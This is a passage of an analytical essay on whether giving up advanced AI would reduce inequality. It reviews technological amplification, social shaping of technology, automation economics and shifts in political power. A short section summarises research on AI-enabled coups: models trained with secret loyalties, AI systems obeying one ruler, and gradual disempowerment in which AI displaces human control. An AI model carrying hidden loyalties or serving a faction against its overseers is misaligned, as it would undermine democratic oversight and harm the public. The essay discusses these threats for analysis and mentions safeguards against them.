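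But the added gap could become large over a long period. Income from one round of amplification can pay for the education, equipment and connections that count as capacity in the next. If the multipliers of 1.5 and 1.1 apply five times in a row, the richer person goes from having 5 times as much as the poorer to almost 24 times as much. The Gini coefficient reaches 0.46, close to its two-person maximum of 0.5. Someone who accepts amplification can therefore still think D is large in the long run. But a world without advanced AI would still have computers, factories and financial markets, which would keep multiplying many of the same advantages.

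The amplification view can also support a pause. If a society used the delay to raise the poorer person's capacity from 2 to 4, a later technology that multiplied everything by 1.5 would produce 15 and 6, with a Gini coefficient of 0.21. The improvement would come entirely from what people did during the pause. A pause would achieve nothing or make matters worse if nobody improved the schools, or if the richer person used the time to get further ahead.

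### Laptops in Peru

The best experiments on the kind of case Toyama describes come from One Laptop per Child, a project that began at MIT and supplied cheap, sturdy laptops to schoolchildren in 40 countries. Peru bought about 900,000 of them. The first large trial there, reported in *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017), covered 318 rural primary schools, some of them randomly chosen to receive the laptops. The programme raised the number of computers per student from 0.12 to 1.18. After 15 months, children in the schools with laptops were using computers much more, but their maths and language scores were no better than those in the other schools.

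Fifteen months may be too short for teachers to learn to use laptops well. In *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026) report results over the following decade from another 531 schools, also randomly assigned to receive laptops or not. They found no improvement in test scores and no effect on whether children finished school or went to university. They can rule out an average gain in second-grade scores of more than 0.05 standard deviations, which is very small compared with the ordinary spread between pupils. The share of children who moved up a grade each year fell by about one percentage point.

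The survey evidence fits Toyama's explanation quite well, because every child had a laptop but there was very little teaching for it to amplify. Teachers in the laptop schools were much more likely to have received training, but their own digital skills didn't improve, and they used computers in class only a little more than other teachers. Children became better at using these laptops, but not at reasoning or vocabulary.

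Still, the average result would be the same if the laptops were no use to anybody. A better test of Toyama's view is whether children with more advantages gained more, or lost less. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, splits the children by their caregivers' education. In fourth grade, the programme lowered the scores of children whose caregivers had not finished primary school by 0.46 standard deviations in maths and 0.52 in reading. The other children's losses were about 0.13 and 0.15, small enough to be due to chance. Toyama would expect this pattern, but it comes from a single year group of about 1,400 children. In eighth grade, in other year groups, the pattern was reversed. The effect was slightly better for children of less-educated caregivers than for the rest, though the difference was on the edge of statistical significance.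 I would not conclude from these figures that the laptops either widened or narrowed inequality.

Another result from Peru is harder for Toyama to explain. Cueto and colleagues cite research by Lakdawala and others on schools there that received internet access. Second-grade scores rose by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations after one year, and by 0.06 to 0.11 after five. This was not a randomised trial, and the schools may have differed from the ones that got laptops. But if the result is right, a technology can help ordinary schools in a poor country once they have had time to adapt to it, and the choice of technology matters as well as the quality of the school.

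### AI advice for businesses and call centres

Two studies of early AI assistants came to opposite conclusions about who gains most. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, giving a random group of them an AI adviser that used OpenAI's GPT-4. They detected no effect on the average business, but owners who were already doing well gained just over 15%, while those who were doing badly did about 8% worse. In the worked example, these figures would turn 10 and 2 into 11.5 and 1.84, raising the Gini coefficient from 0.33 to 0.36.

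Otis and colleagues traced the difference to what owners did with the advice, as neither the owners' questions nor the answers they got could explain it. The stronger owners were better at choosing which suggestions to follow and at carrying them out. This is probably the cleanest case in the literature of people differing in their capacity to use the same technology, because everyone in the group had the same adviser and the researchers knew beforehand whose business was doing well. The result comes from splitting the sample into groups, so it is less certain than an average effect would be.

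In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found nearly the reverse. They followed 5,172 customer-support agents as a company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the newest and least skilled gained the most. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. In a made-up example, if a tool multiplies the weaker person's capacity by 1.3 and leaves the stronger person's unchanged, capacities of 10 and 2 become 10 and 2.6, and the Gini coefficient falls to 0.29.

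Both results can be true because the two jobs differ. A support agent handles problems that other agents have solved many times, so an assistant can pass the best agents' methods on to the rest, while the best agents have little left to learn. A business owner has to decide which of several plausible ideas suits a particular shop. Tichenor and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in news, where gaps in knowledge can close if a fact is simple and coverage continues until everyone has heard it, as probably happened with the Moon landing in 1969. So the multiplier doesn't always grow with capacity, and it can shrink when there is a limit to how well a task can be done.

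That is a real problem for the claim that technology makes the rich proportionately richer, but less of one for the claim that it strengthens whoever is in charge. The customer-support company chose the assistant and owned the results. An expert whose methods any beginner can use may also find it harder to ask for higher pay. Support agents' output can therefore become more equal while their employer gains power over all of them.

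Both studies also used models that are now old. A modern agent can carry out much of a plan itself, so its owner needs less skill at following advice but may need more money for computing. Amplification requires some human capacity to multiply, so the theory would not fit well with AI that replaces that capacity.

### What would count against it

The call-centre case shows how easily a defender of the theory can explain away a contrary result. If novices gain most, the defender can say that the institution being amplified was the company. The defender can also attribute a telecentre's success to a capable manager and its failure to the lack of one. Drago's complaint that determinism can fit any outcome applies here too. Toyama nevertheless calls amplification "remarkably consistent in predicting outcomes" in *Technological Amplification in International Development*, an abstract for a 2016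 scientific meeting. On his website, though, he says only that technology amplifies human forces "for the most part", and he doesn't say how many exceptions would show the theory to be wrong.

Researchers can test the theory if they decide in advance whose capacity they mean and measure it before the technology arrives. Three kinds of result would then refute it if they occurred often. The first is that researchers give everyone the same technology and the weakest gain the most proportionally, without extra help. This has already happened in customer support, if capacity means the skill of individual workers. The second is that a failing school or health service recovers after getting only the technology. The third is that the technology changes what people want, leaving no fixed intention for it to amplify.

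Toyama himself reports a possible example of this last kind, citing evidence that cable television gave women in rural India more power. Anthropologists have also found that programmes with urban values change rural attitudes. He calls these findings encouraging but thinks they are small compared with the hopes people once had for educational television. When he wrote, half of Indian households had a television, but illiteracy and poverty were still widespread.

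That reply addresses only the size of the effect, while the objection is about its kind. A better defence is that television amplified the intentions of the people who made the programmes. The Population Media Center, a charity, makes soap operas to influence birth rates and health. But if so, the intentions came from outside the village, and amplifying them weakened the authority of people inside it. A technology that connects institutions can change who ranks highest within one of them by bringing in power from another. If advanced AI did this, giving it up would protect some local hierarchies, and the effect on inequality would depend on whether they were steeper than the ones that would have replaced them.

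## The view that people choose what a technology becomes

In Toyama's examples, the technology has already been designed when it reaches its users. A laptop designed at MIT arrives at a school in Peru, and its effects depend on the school. Social shaping starts earlier, with the people who decided on the laptop's design. Its supporters think that designers could usually have built something else, that the version we get reflects who influenced those decisions, and that another version would have had different effects. If they are right, comparing a world with advanced AI to a world without it can't give a single value for D, because there are several possible worlds with advanced AI.

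### How the bicycle got its shape

The best-known case is the bicycle. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) objected to histories in which the high-wheeled penny-farthing leads step by step to the modern machine. In the 1880s, many very different designs were serious rivals. Some that now look like dead ends sold commercially, while Lawson's Bicyclette, with its fairly low front wheel and chain-driven back wheel, was a commercial failure.

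Pinch and Bijker start by finding the "relevant social groups", each made up of people who give the machine the same meaning. They then list each group's problems with it and the possible solutions. Young men "of means and nerve" rode the penny-farthing for sport. Convention kept women off it, and in 1885 a magazine told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Some people hated bicycles enough to push sticks into the wheels. Solutions could be social as well as mechanical. Women could ride more easily if makers lowered the wheel, or if the public got used to women in trousers.

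Pinch and Bijker's last step is to ask how the argument ended, which they call closure. Dunlop and other supporters first promoted the air tyre as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists didn't think vibration was a problem, most engineers thought the tyre was a monstrosity, and the public laughed at it. Then racers tried it and beat everyone else. In 1890 a rider on air tyres won every English championship for low-wheeled "safety" bicycles, and three years later the organisers dropped the championships for high-wheelers. The tyre had won over cyclists and the public as a way to go faster rather than as a cure for vibration.

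A determinist can reply that the air tyre was simply better. Pinch and Bijker answer that speed need not be what matters most in a bicycle, and that a race track is a poor guide to ordinary roads. I think both sides have a point. Once cyclists had agreed to judge tyres by racing them, the tyres' physical properties decided the result, but cyclists didn't have to choose that test. People have much less freedom to choose the test when they compete for customers or prepare for war, because their rivals help to set it.

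Klein and Kleinman (2002) argue, more damagingly, in *The Social Construction of Technology* that this method treats the groups as equals and assumes that all of them take part. Researchers find the groups by asking participants who else mattered, so they can easily miss people the participants excluded entirely. The method also describes agreement without explaining why one group's version won. Studying how technology affects the distribution of power requires a case in which some groups started with much more power than others.

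### Who controls the machine tool

The historian David Noble studied such a case in *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979), which compares two ways of automating the machine tools, such as lathes, that cut metal into parts. In the 1940s skilled machinists worked these tools with cranks and levers, so they had a good deal of control over how fast the work went. With "record-playback", which General Electric (GE) and others developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made the first part while a tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then repeated them. With "numerical control", programmers in an office wrote the instructions from the engineering drawing. Record-playback could match numerical control's accuracy of a thousandth of an inch, but it still depended on the machinist's skill.

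Industry chose numerical control over record-playback. GE's engineers began their automation project in secret, just after the biggest strike in the company's history, which machinists had led. One person who saw a demonstration of record-playback said, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." A consulting engineer at GE told Noble that numerical control let management set the speeds and output that record-playback left to the machinist.

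Noble admits that there were other reasons. Record-playback could not make the most complex aircraft parts, which needed cutting along four or five axes. Numerical control was also expected to save more on templates and labour. Between 1949 and 1959 the American military spent at least $62 million on it, and the Air Force paid to put more than 100 of the machines in its suppliers' factories. Because all these causes favoured numerical control, the history can't show that the wish for control would have been enough on its own. But small firms never saw record-playback, so the cheapest design for an ordinary workshop never had a fair chance to compete.

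The chosen design also gave managers less control than they had hoped. Drills wandered, cutters wore down and programs had mistakes, so a skilled operator had to stand by and adjust the machine. Operators used the same adjustments to slow the work, often setting the speed dial to 70 or 80% of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130%. Others locked the dials and then had trouble getting usable parts.

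Noble found that factories using the same type of machine differed widely in who could change its programs. At GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could do so, and a machine that failed at night might stand idle until morning. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators rewrote programs as they saw fit. Their union had hired a government computing centre to study the new technology and had won a formal say in how companies used it. Noble says this was unusual even in Norway. The contrast is good evidence that people can choose how to use a machine, but it weakens the claim that the design decided who was in control.

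Critics thought Noble had overstated the harm to workers. In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, the head of a toolmaking company wrote that small workshops bought numerical control because it was economical for batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, and that he had never seen it work well without an experienced machinist in charge. He said such workshops had about 90% of the machines. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied that plants with more than a hundred employees had 60% of them. But Fallows was also unconvinced that automation almost inevitably makes workers less skilled.

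### Which inventions get made

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a similar argument about whole economies in their book *Power and Progress*. Acemoglu summarised it in a lecture for UNESCO, which Le Grand Continent published as *The Future Of AI Depends On The Choices We Make* (2024). They dispute the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that better technology automatically raises wages because more productive firms want more workers.

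The trouble is that there are two kinds of productivity. Average productivity is output divided by the number of workers. A firm deciding whether to hire looks at marginal productivity, which is how much one more worker would add. Here is an invented factory with two possible new machines:

| | Workers | Output | Output per worker | Added by one more worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 8 |
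| With a machine that replaces workers | 20 | 1,200 | 60 | 1 |
| With a machine that assists them | 100 | 1,500 | 15 | 12 |

The machine that replaces workers raises average productivity far more, but it leaves the firm with almost no reason to hire. Acemoglu illustrates this with a joke about a future factory staffed only by a man and his dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog stops him from touching the machines. The factory would not hire a second man even if the machines became twice as good.

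Acemoglu and Johnson think that the people who control investment decide which machines get built, and that they follow their own interests and their own idea of progress. Henry Ford, seeking profit, automated a great deal but also created new work in maintenance, engineering and accounting, and employment boomed. Workers got a fair share of the gains partly because unions forced companies to pay it. Acemoglu says that American unions then weakened, business leaders became less willing to share, and companies brought in robots without creating enough new tasks for people. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo find that automation accounts for about 60% to 70% of the changes in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2016.

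That figure measures what automation did, but it doesn't show that companies in 1980 had an equally profitable way to make workers more useful, the part of the argument that matters most for AI. Ford's example shows that such an option existed once.

### How AI came to be called inevitable

If the ideas of powerful people steer technology, the idea that advanced AI is inevitable is an important one. Fisher and Severini trace it to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the growth of coal mining to a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that the curve of progress would be almost vertical by 2025. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that a technological "singularity" was certain, although nobody could yet say how it would happen. Ten years later he added that people would do anything to reach it first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended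 the curve back to the Big Bang. By 2021 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was calling the future AI would bring "unstoppable".

Fisher and Severini conclude that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The history of a belief doesn't show that it is false. But if each company races because it expects the others to, then the likelihood that human-level AI gets built depends partly on expectations, which can change. No company can change them alone, so even people who dislike the belief find it hard to escape.

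Several other writers have noticed who benefits from the claim that AI is inevitable. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares essays that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published in autumn 2024. He finds that both present human-level AI as the next stage of history and their own kind of company as indispensable to it. He doesn't test whether readers were persuaded. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, cite research showing that the governments of China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI as inevitable in their policy documents, and that the money they had invested then created pressure for results. They also say that people who warn of extinction treat AI's course as fixed. This seems wrong to me, since their own example is an institute that wants the world to be able to switch off AI development.

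Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, uses smartphones as an example of people changing course. Phones once seemed an unavoidable part of childhood, but then American school districts began to ban them. These bans restricted where children could use phones, while companies kept making them. The example is therefore much better evidence that people can choose how a technology is used than that they can give it up.

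Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject inevitability for a different reason in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting organisations to adopt them. Adoption is slow because people have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to rearrange the whole building. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to take decades too. They expect people to make choices throughout that time, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. They oppose policies that would keep AI in a few hands, partly because these would concentrate power.

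Their timetable assumes that AI has to fit into existing organisations. But a new company that uses agents for nearly everything has no old habits to change, and it can take customers from established companies. Individuals have also taken up AI very quickly, but asking a chatbot for help is a much smaller change than rebuilding a firm, so this is only limited evidence against their prediction.

### AI that assists and AI that replaces

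All this makes "AI or no AI" a badly posed choice. Suppose AI will end up either mostly replacing workers, with probability q, or mostly assisting them. Let G₀ be the Gini coefficient without advanced AI, and let G_R and G_A be the coefficients in the replacing and assisting worlds. Then the effect of giving it up is

D = G₀ − (q × G_R + (1 − q) × G_A)

With made-up values of 0.40 for G₀, 0.50 for G_R and 0.35 for G_A, abandonment reduces expected inequality only if q is above one third. If q is 0.8, abandonment reduces it by 0.07 (D = −0.07). Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 would reduce it by 0.09, so in this example steering AI reduces inequality more than giving it up. Two people could agree about what each kind of AI would do and still disagree about abandonment, because one of them thinks it is too late to steer AI toward the kind that reduces inequality.

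Giving up advanced AI can also be a way to steer AI development. A ban on AI above a certain capability level that leaves weaker tools legal is a decision about what the technology should become. The choice of form matters less if some technologies require central control whatever their design, as Langdon Winner holds.

The most serious objection is that replacement will win in the end because it is cheaper. The founders of Mechanize say this about full automation, and the arithmetic is on their side. If a worker earns w an hour and completes a tasks an hour with AI's help, and the AI costs c_A per task when it assists and c_R when it works alone, then employing the worker is cheaper only while

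w/a + c_A < c_R

If a worker earns $30 an hour and completes ten tasks an hour, labor costs $3 per task. If AI costs $0.50 per task when it assists the worker and $5 when it works alone, each task costs $3.50 with the worker, who therefore keeps the job. If both AI costs then fall by 90%, each task costs $3.05 with the worker and $0.50 without. To match the machine's cost, the worker would have to accept $4.50 an hour.

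Several things could prevent this. The worker might catch expensive mistakes, as machinists did, customers might pay extra for a person, or the law might require one. A government could also change the prices. A tax of $2.55 per automated task would make the two methods cost the same. The Air Force did roughly the reverse when it paid for machines that most firms could not afford. But if the product is easy to trade, a country that taxes automation will lose business to one that doesn't, unless it also taxes the imports or gets the other country to tax automation too.

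Companies also do not always choose the cheapest method. GE's managers at Lynn put up with idle machines and poor parts to keep operators away from the programs. This is evidence that cost alone does not determine which methods companies use, but workers can take little comfort from it, because the managers accepted these losses to keep control.

The objection gets stronger as AI improves. Ford's new tasks helped workers because only people could do them. Advanced AI can by definition do at least most of the work people do, and it could probably do many of the new tasks too. So the choice between assisting and replacing workers looks real only while AI still depends on human work. After that, design alone wouldn't keep people in most jobs, and it would take a law or a subsidy to do so.

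### When a choice lasts

Economists use the term "path dependence" for cases in which an early choice persists because leaving it has become expensive. Suppose a firm could save s a year by changing to a better design, switching costs K, and the interest rate is r. The firm gains by switching only if

s/r > K

If a better design would save $1 million a year, switching to it is worth $20 million at 5% interest, so the worse design survives as long as switching costs more than that. Common standards raise the cost of switching, because a firm that leaves one can no longer easily work with its suppliers and customers. Infrastructure raises it too. Most British railways settled on a narrower track than the Great Western's because companies had already laid far more narrow track, even though trains on the wider track ran faster in trials in the 1840s.

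The Air Force pushed its suppliers to use APT as the standard programming language for numerical control. APT could guide a tool along five axes but needed a large computer and highly trained programmers. According to Noble, this held back simpler languages for a decade and kept firms that couldn't afford APT out of military work.

A newcomer has no old equipment to write off, so it doesn't have to pay K. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) describes how Japanese firms, with government support, built less precise machines without the costly sensors used in American ones. At first these machines were no good for aircraft, but they suited many other industries and were much cheaper. By 1981 Japan had more than 60% of the world market for computer-controlled lathes, and the United States had about 10%.

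So competition displaced the expensive design the Air Force had chosen, but it did not bring back record-playback. The cheap Japanese machines also ran on programs, and as they spread, production workers lost jobs. Boustan and colleagues estimate that an American industry with 10 percentage points more exposure to the new machines had about 9% higher labour productivity and 11% fewer production workers, while the workers' share of the value they produced fell by 1.6 points. They measured exposure from the tools each industry had used in 1958 and from what foreign makers later exported, so the results are less likely to reflect only American firms' decisions. This is roughly what someone who expects replacement to win would predict.

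But the job losses fell mainly on workers outside unions. Unionised firms may have bought the machines later or reduced their workforces more gradually. Cheap microprocessors also made it practical for operators to write and edit programs at the machine, which reopened the question of who should control it. The plants at Lynn and Kongsberg settled that question in opposite ways with the same equipment. Competition strongly affected the price of the machine but had much less effect on who controlled it.

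Some technologies never settle into a fixed design. Klein and Kleinman cite Rosen, who attributed the constant redesign of mountain bikes to flexible production methods that emerged in the 1970s. AI models are more like mountain bikes than railways, since developers replace them often and can change their behaviour without building a new factory. The data centres, technical standards and contracts around them will be harder to change. A rule that AI must assist workers could last a long time in a field such as medicine, where a national regulator can keep out any newcomer who ignores it. In software, where rivals can sell from abroad, the same rule would last only as long as other governments enforced it too.

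## The view that AI would change who holds power

A rule that AI must assist workers only works if the government is strong enough to enforce it and voters can make the government do so. Some writers expect advanced AI to weaken both the government and voters, however companies design it, because rulers and owners would no longer need most people's work. If they are right, giving up advanced AI would make a large difference to who holds power, even if AI would have made everybody richer.

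### Technologies that need a certain politics

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) distinguished technologies that people can design to serve political ends from technologies that need a particular kind of politics. Noble's machine tools are an example of the first kind, since managers could choose the version that took control away from machinists. The atom bomb is of the second kind because it needs a strict and secretive chain of command, even in a democracy. Winner also allowed for weaker cases, in which a technology suits some kinds of politics better than others. He thought solar power suited local control, for example.

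Winner's famous example of political design has not held up well. Robert Moses, who built New York's parks and roads from the 1920s, put about 200 low bridges over the parkways on Long Island. Winner wrote that Moses made them low to keep out buses, and with them the poor and black people who might have ridden to the beach. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to two interviews in a 1974 biography of Moses, one with an engineer who had worked for him and one with a planner who had measured a bridge and found eleven feet of clearance at the kerb. But American parkways already excluded buses and lorries, so higher bridges would not have let them in, and people could reach the beaches by ordinary roads. Moses did veto a railway branch to Jones Beach, and Joerges calls him an undemocratic scoundrel. In the preface to a later edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*,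 Winner replied that, whatever one thinks of the bridges, they can inspire people to look for other political artefacts.

Joerges's criticism doesn't affect the argument about the bomb, which is the one that matters for AI. The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, calls AI an inherently political technology that would corrode liberal democracy even if it worked exactly as intended. But AI is not much like the bomb, because anybody can run a small model on a laptop without a chain of command. The case for calling it inherently political is that modern democracies grew up in economies that depended on the work of most adults. AI that did this work would remove one obstacle to dictatorship, though it would not make dictatorship necessary.

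### Why rulers have needed people

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp the head of the German government. The army would not fire on them. But workers all over the country went on strike, officials in the ministries ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He controlled the capital, but he gave up after four days because he couldn't get people to run the country for him.

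Rulers have usually needed soldiers, tax collectors and farmers, and owners have needed workers, all of whom could refuse. This gives people at the top a reason to offer wages, schools or votes. As a rough rule, a self-interested ruler will make a concession if

chance of refusal × cost of refusal > cost of the concession

Suppose a ruling class that denies people the vote faces a 30% chance of a general strike that would cost it 100, while granting the vote would cost it 20 in higher taxes. The expected loss from refusing is 30, so it grants the vote. If machines then took over 80% of the work, a strike would cost only 20 and the expected loss from refusing would fall to 6. That is less than the 20 in taxes, so the ruling class would refuse, even though its morals hadn't changed.

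Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, applies this reasoning to the whole history of states. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and democracy became common only in the past two hundred years or so. Two centuries is not long for a social trend. Witch-hunting in Europe rose and fell over about the same length of time, and the democracies of ancient Greece lasted only a few hundred years.

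He takes his explanation from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that industry gave the people at the top less to lose from democracy and made it riskier to refuse. Landowners had good reason to fear voters, because an estate is easy to divide among the people who farm it. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrial employers also gain from educated workers, so they object less to paying for schools. And crowds in cities and conscripts with guns became more dangerous to ignore.

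Full automation would reverse both changes. Strikes would achieve nothing, and machines might put down protests. A large class living on welfare payments would also want more redistribution, and that would not give owners better workers in return. Garfinkel estimated about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies in a thousand years than today, if people and states still exist then. He admits that theories of democratisation are very hard to confirm and that this one leaves out culture. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) also treats modern democracy as the product of unusual conditions that may not last.

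### Soldiers and the vote

The claim about armies is the easiest part to check against history, and good examples support it. In Athens, the poor citizens who rowed the warships also voted in the assembly. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle", and most Swedish men got the vote in 1909, eight years after a law that extended conscription. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and lowered the age to 19 for men who had served in the war. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

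But Prussia had conscription from 1814 and until 1918 kept an electoral system that gave the most weight to the people who paid the most tax. The Soviet Union had one of the largest conscript armies in history and no free elections. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 without serving in any army. Finland, which no longer had its own army, gave the vote to all adult men and women in 1906 after a general strike. So conscription was neither necessary for a wide franchise nor enough to produce one. The Finnish case fits the broader idea that rulers concede power to people who can refuse to cooperate, but that idea is much harder to refute, because nearly everyone can refuse to cooperate in some way.

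Rights can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither took the vote away from anyone. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which people lose their rights as soon as rulers stop needing them as soldiers. These examples offer less reassurance about AI, because both countries still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers.

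New weapons have changed whom rulers need in the past. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) gives the example of the samurai, who lost their place in Japanese society once conscripted peasants had modern rifles. Rifles made ordinary people more useful, but Carvalho fears that AI will make them less useful, so that rich people, skilled people and labourers no longer depend on one another and elites have a reason to undo reforms such as public education.

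### From neglect to loss of control

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine focus more on budgets than on revolts. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff, then lay off people at higher and higher levels. As owners and governments come to earn their money from AI, they would gain less from spending on ordinary people. Drago and Laine compare this to countries that depend on oil revenue, whose governments often neglect their citizens because they don't rely on taxing them. They warn that today's power structures could then become "permanent and frozen".

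The comparison is useful partly because oil has affected countries differently. Norway found its oil in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy, and it still spends heavily on its citizens. Institutions that exist before the money arrives can evidently survive it, as Toyama would expect. But no country has yet had an income that required almost nobody's work. Norway still needs nurses, engineers and taxpayers, and even the most autocratic oil state needs guards.

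The arguments so far have human winners, but *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that owners and rulers could lose control too. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also run on human work and thought, so they stop functioning if people's needs go entirely unmet. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas wanted wages, and because the customer earned some too. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and pay for work is about 60% of national income. If AI did the work, by default most of the money would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

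This could happen without anyone planning it. A company whose managers check every decision would lose customers to one that lets AI systems decide faster, so its owners would hand over more decisions too. Students would put less effort into skills they expected machines to have soon, which would speed up the replacement of people. The paper distinguishes a milder outcome, in which people remain rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from a worse one, in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The milder outcome would be hard to notice because economic growth would look excellent.

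A small group might also take power quickly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that plotters have always needed many people's cooperation, which Kapp failed to get, and that AI systems could take those people's place. A head of state could fill the army and the ministries with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into models that others then use for government or defence. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

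This danger depends heavily on how AI systems are designed. A system that refuses illegal orders would be doing what German officials did in 1920, perhaps more reliably. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to build in such refusals, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties and share access to powerful systems. The officials could refuse whether or not anyone had planned for it, but someone would have to decide in advance to make an AI system able to refuse, and the person best placed to decide that might be the one giving the orders.

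### How much of the economy would go to owners

The economic part of the argument depends on how easily machines can replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 10% compared with the cost of machines, and firms respond by using about 20% more machines per worker, σ is about 2. The usual production function with a constant elasticity is

Y = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

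where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. If capital and labour each earn what their last unit adds to output, then

capital income / labour income = (a/(1 − a)) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Suppose capital starts with 40% of national income, so the ratio of capital income to labor income is 40/60, or 0.67, and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. If σ is 2, the exponent is one half, the ratio rises tenfold to 6.7, and the capital share becomes 6.7/7.7, or 87%. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the ratio falls to a hundredth of its starting value.

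| σ | Capital share after the rise | Total capital income | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | under 1% | falls by 97% | 2.7 times as high |
| 1 | 40% | 6.3 times as high | 6.3 times as high |
| 2 | 87% | 46 times as high | 4.6 times as high |

Wages rise in every row. With σ at 2, workers are more than four times as rich as before, and owners as a group are 46 times as rich. That might please someone who cares only about poverty, but owners, who used to have less total income than workers, could now outspend them nearly seven to one on lawyers, media and campaigns.

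*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, uses this reasoning to revive an argument of Thomas Piketty's. In 2013 Piketty claimed that wealth tends to concentrate over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or an heir who spends heavily interrupts. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. They argue that if owners keep adding capital without enough workers to use it, its price falls so far that they end up poorer, just as hammers lose their value when there are too few hands to use them. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports this, at least for the United States, where capital does not replace labour easily.

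Robots that can do any job would not need human workers to operate them, so σ would rise above 1 and Piketty's argument would become correct. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for American incomes before redistribution at 0.42 and for wealth at 0.75. If all income came from capital, and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. But the poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, usually a home, and an ordinary house is of little use to an automated economy. Company shares are distributed much more unequally. The richest 1% of households own 54% of them and the poorer half own 1%, so the Gini coefficient for share ownership is at least about 0.9. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

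They expect the gap to keep growing after that. The fastest-growing companies are often private, and only large investors can buy into them. Without wages, a family that had spent its fortune could never earn another one. Faster growth would also make small differences in saving matter more. If two heirs start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 30% a year and the other by 25%, the first will be about seven times as large after 50 years. Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import machines for underused workers to operate. Owning natural resources would help only a little, since these earn about 5% of the world's income.

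### Would the workers' share really vanish?

Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that easier substitution would raise the capital share but doubts that it would reach 100%. Unless machines replace people perfectly in every task, the share can approach 100% only if capital keeps growing faster than labour forever. But people go on investing only if the return covers the wear on their machines and rewards them for waiting. In the worked example with σ at 2, the return falls towards 40% of its starting level as capital accumulates. If it starts at 12% a year, machines lose 5% of their value each year, and savers want another 3%, investment stops adding to the stock once the return has dropped to 8%. The capital share is then 60%, and capital per worker has grown only about fivefold, so the hundredfold rise never happens.

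Fast progress makes this harder to avoid, because it makes last year's machines obsolete. Albrecht thinks advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value a year, so capital would have to return 33% a year, however much of it there was, for accumulation to continue indefinitely. Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be extraordinarily high, because robots would build more robots. They disagree with Albrecht about how productive robots would be compared with how quickly they would become obsolete, and present-day data can't settle that. The answer also matters politically, since workers who kept 40% of income because firms still needed them could still go on strike.

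Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, objects that people will still want things made by other people even if machines can do everything. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that performers could in principle end up with nearly all income even if people had only a mild taste for live concerts, because machine-made goods could become so plentiful that nobody wanted more of them, while the number of human singers stayed the same.

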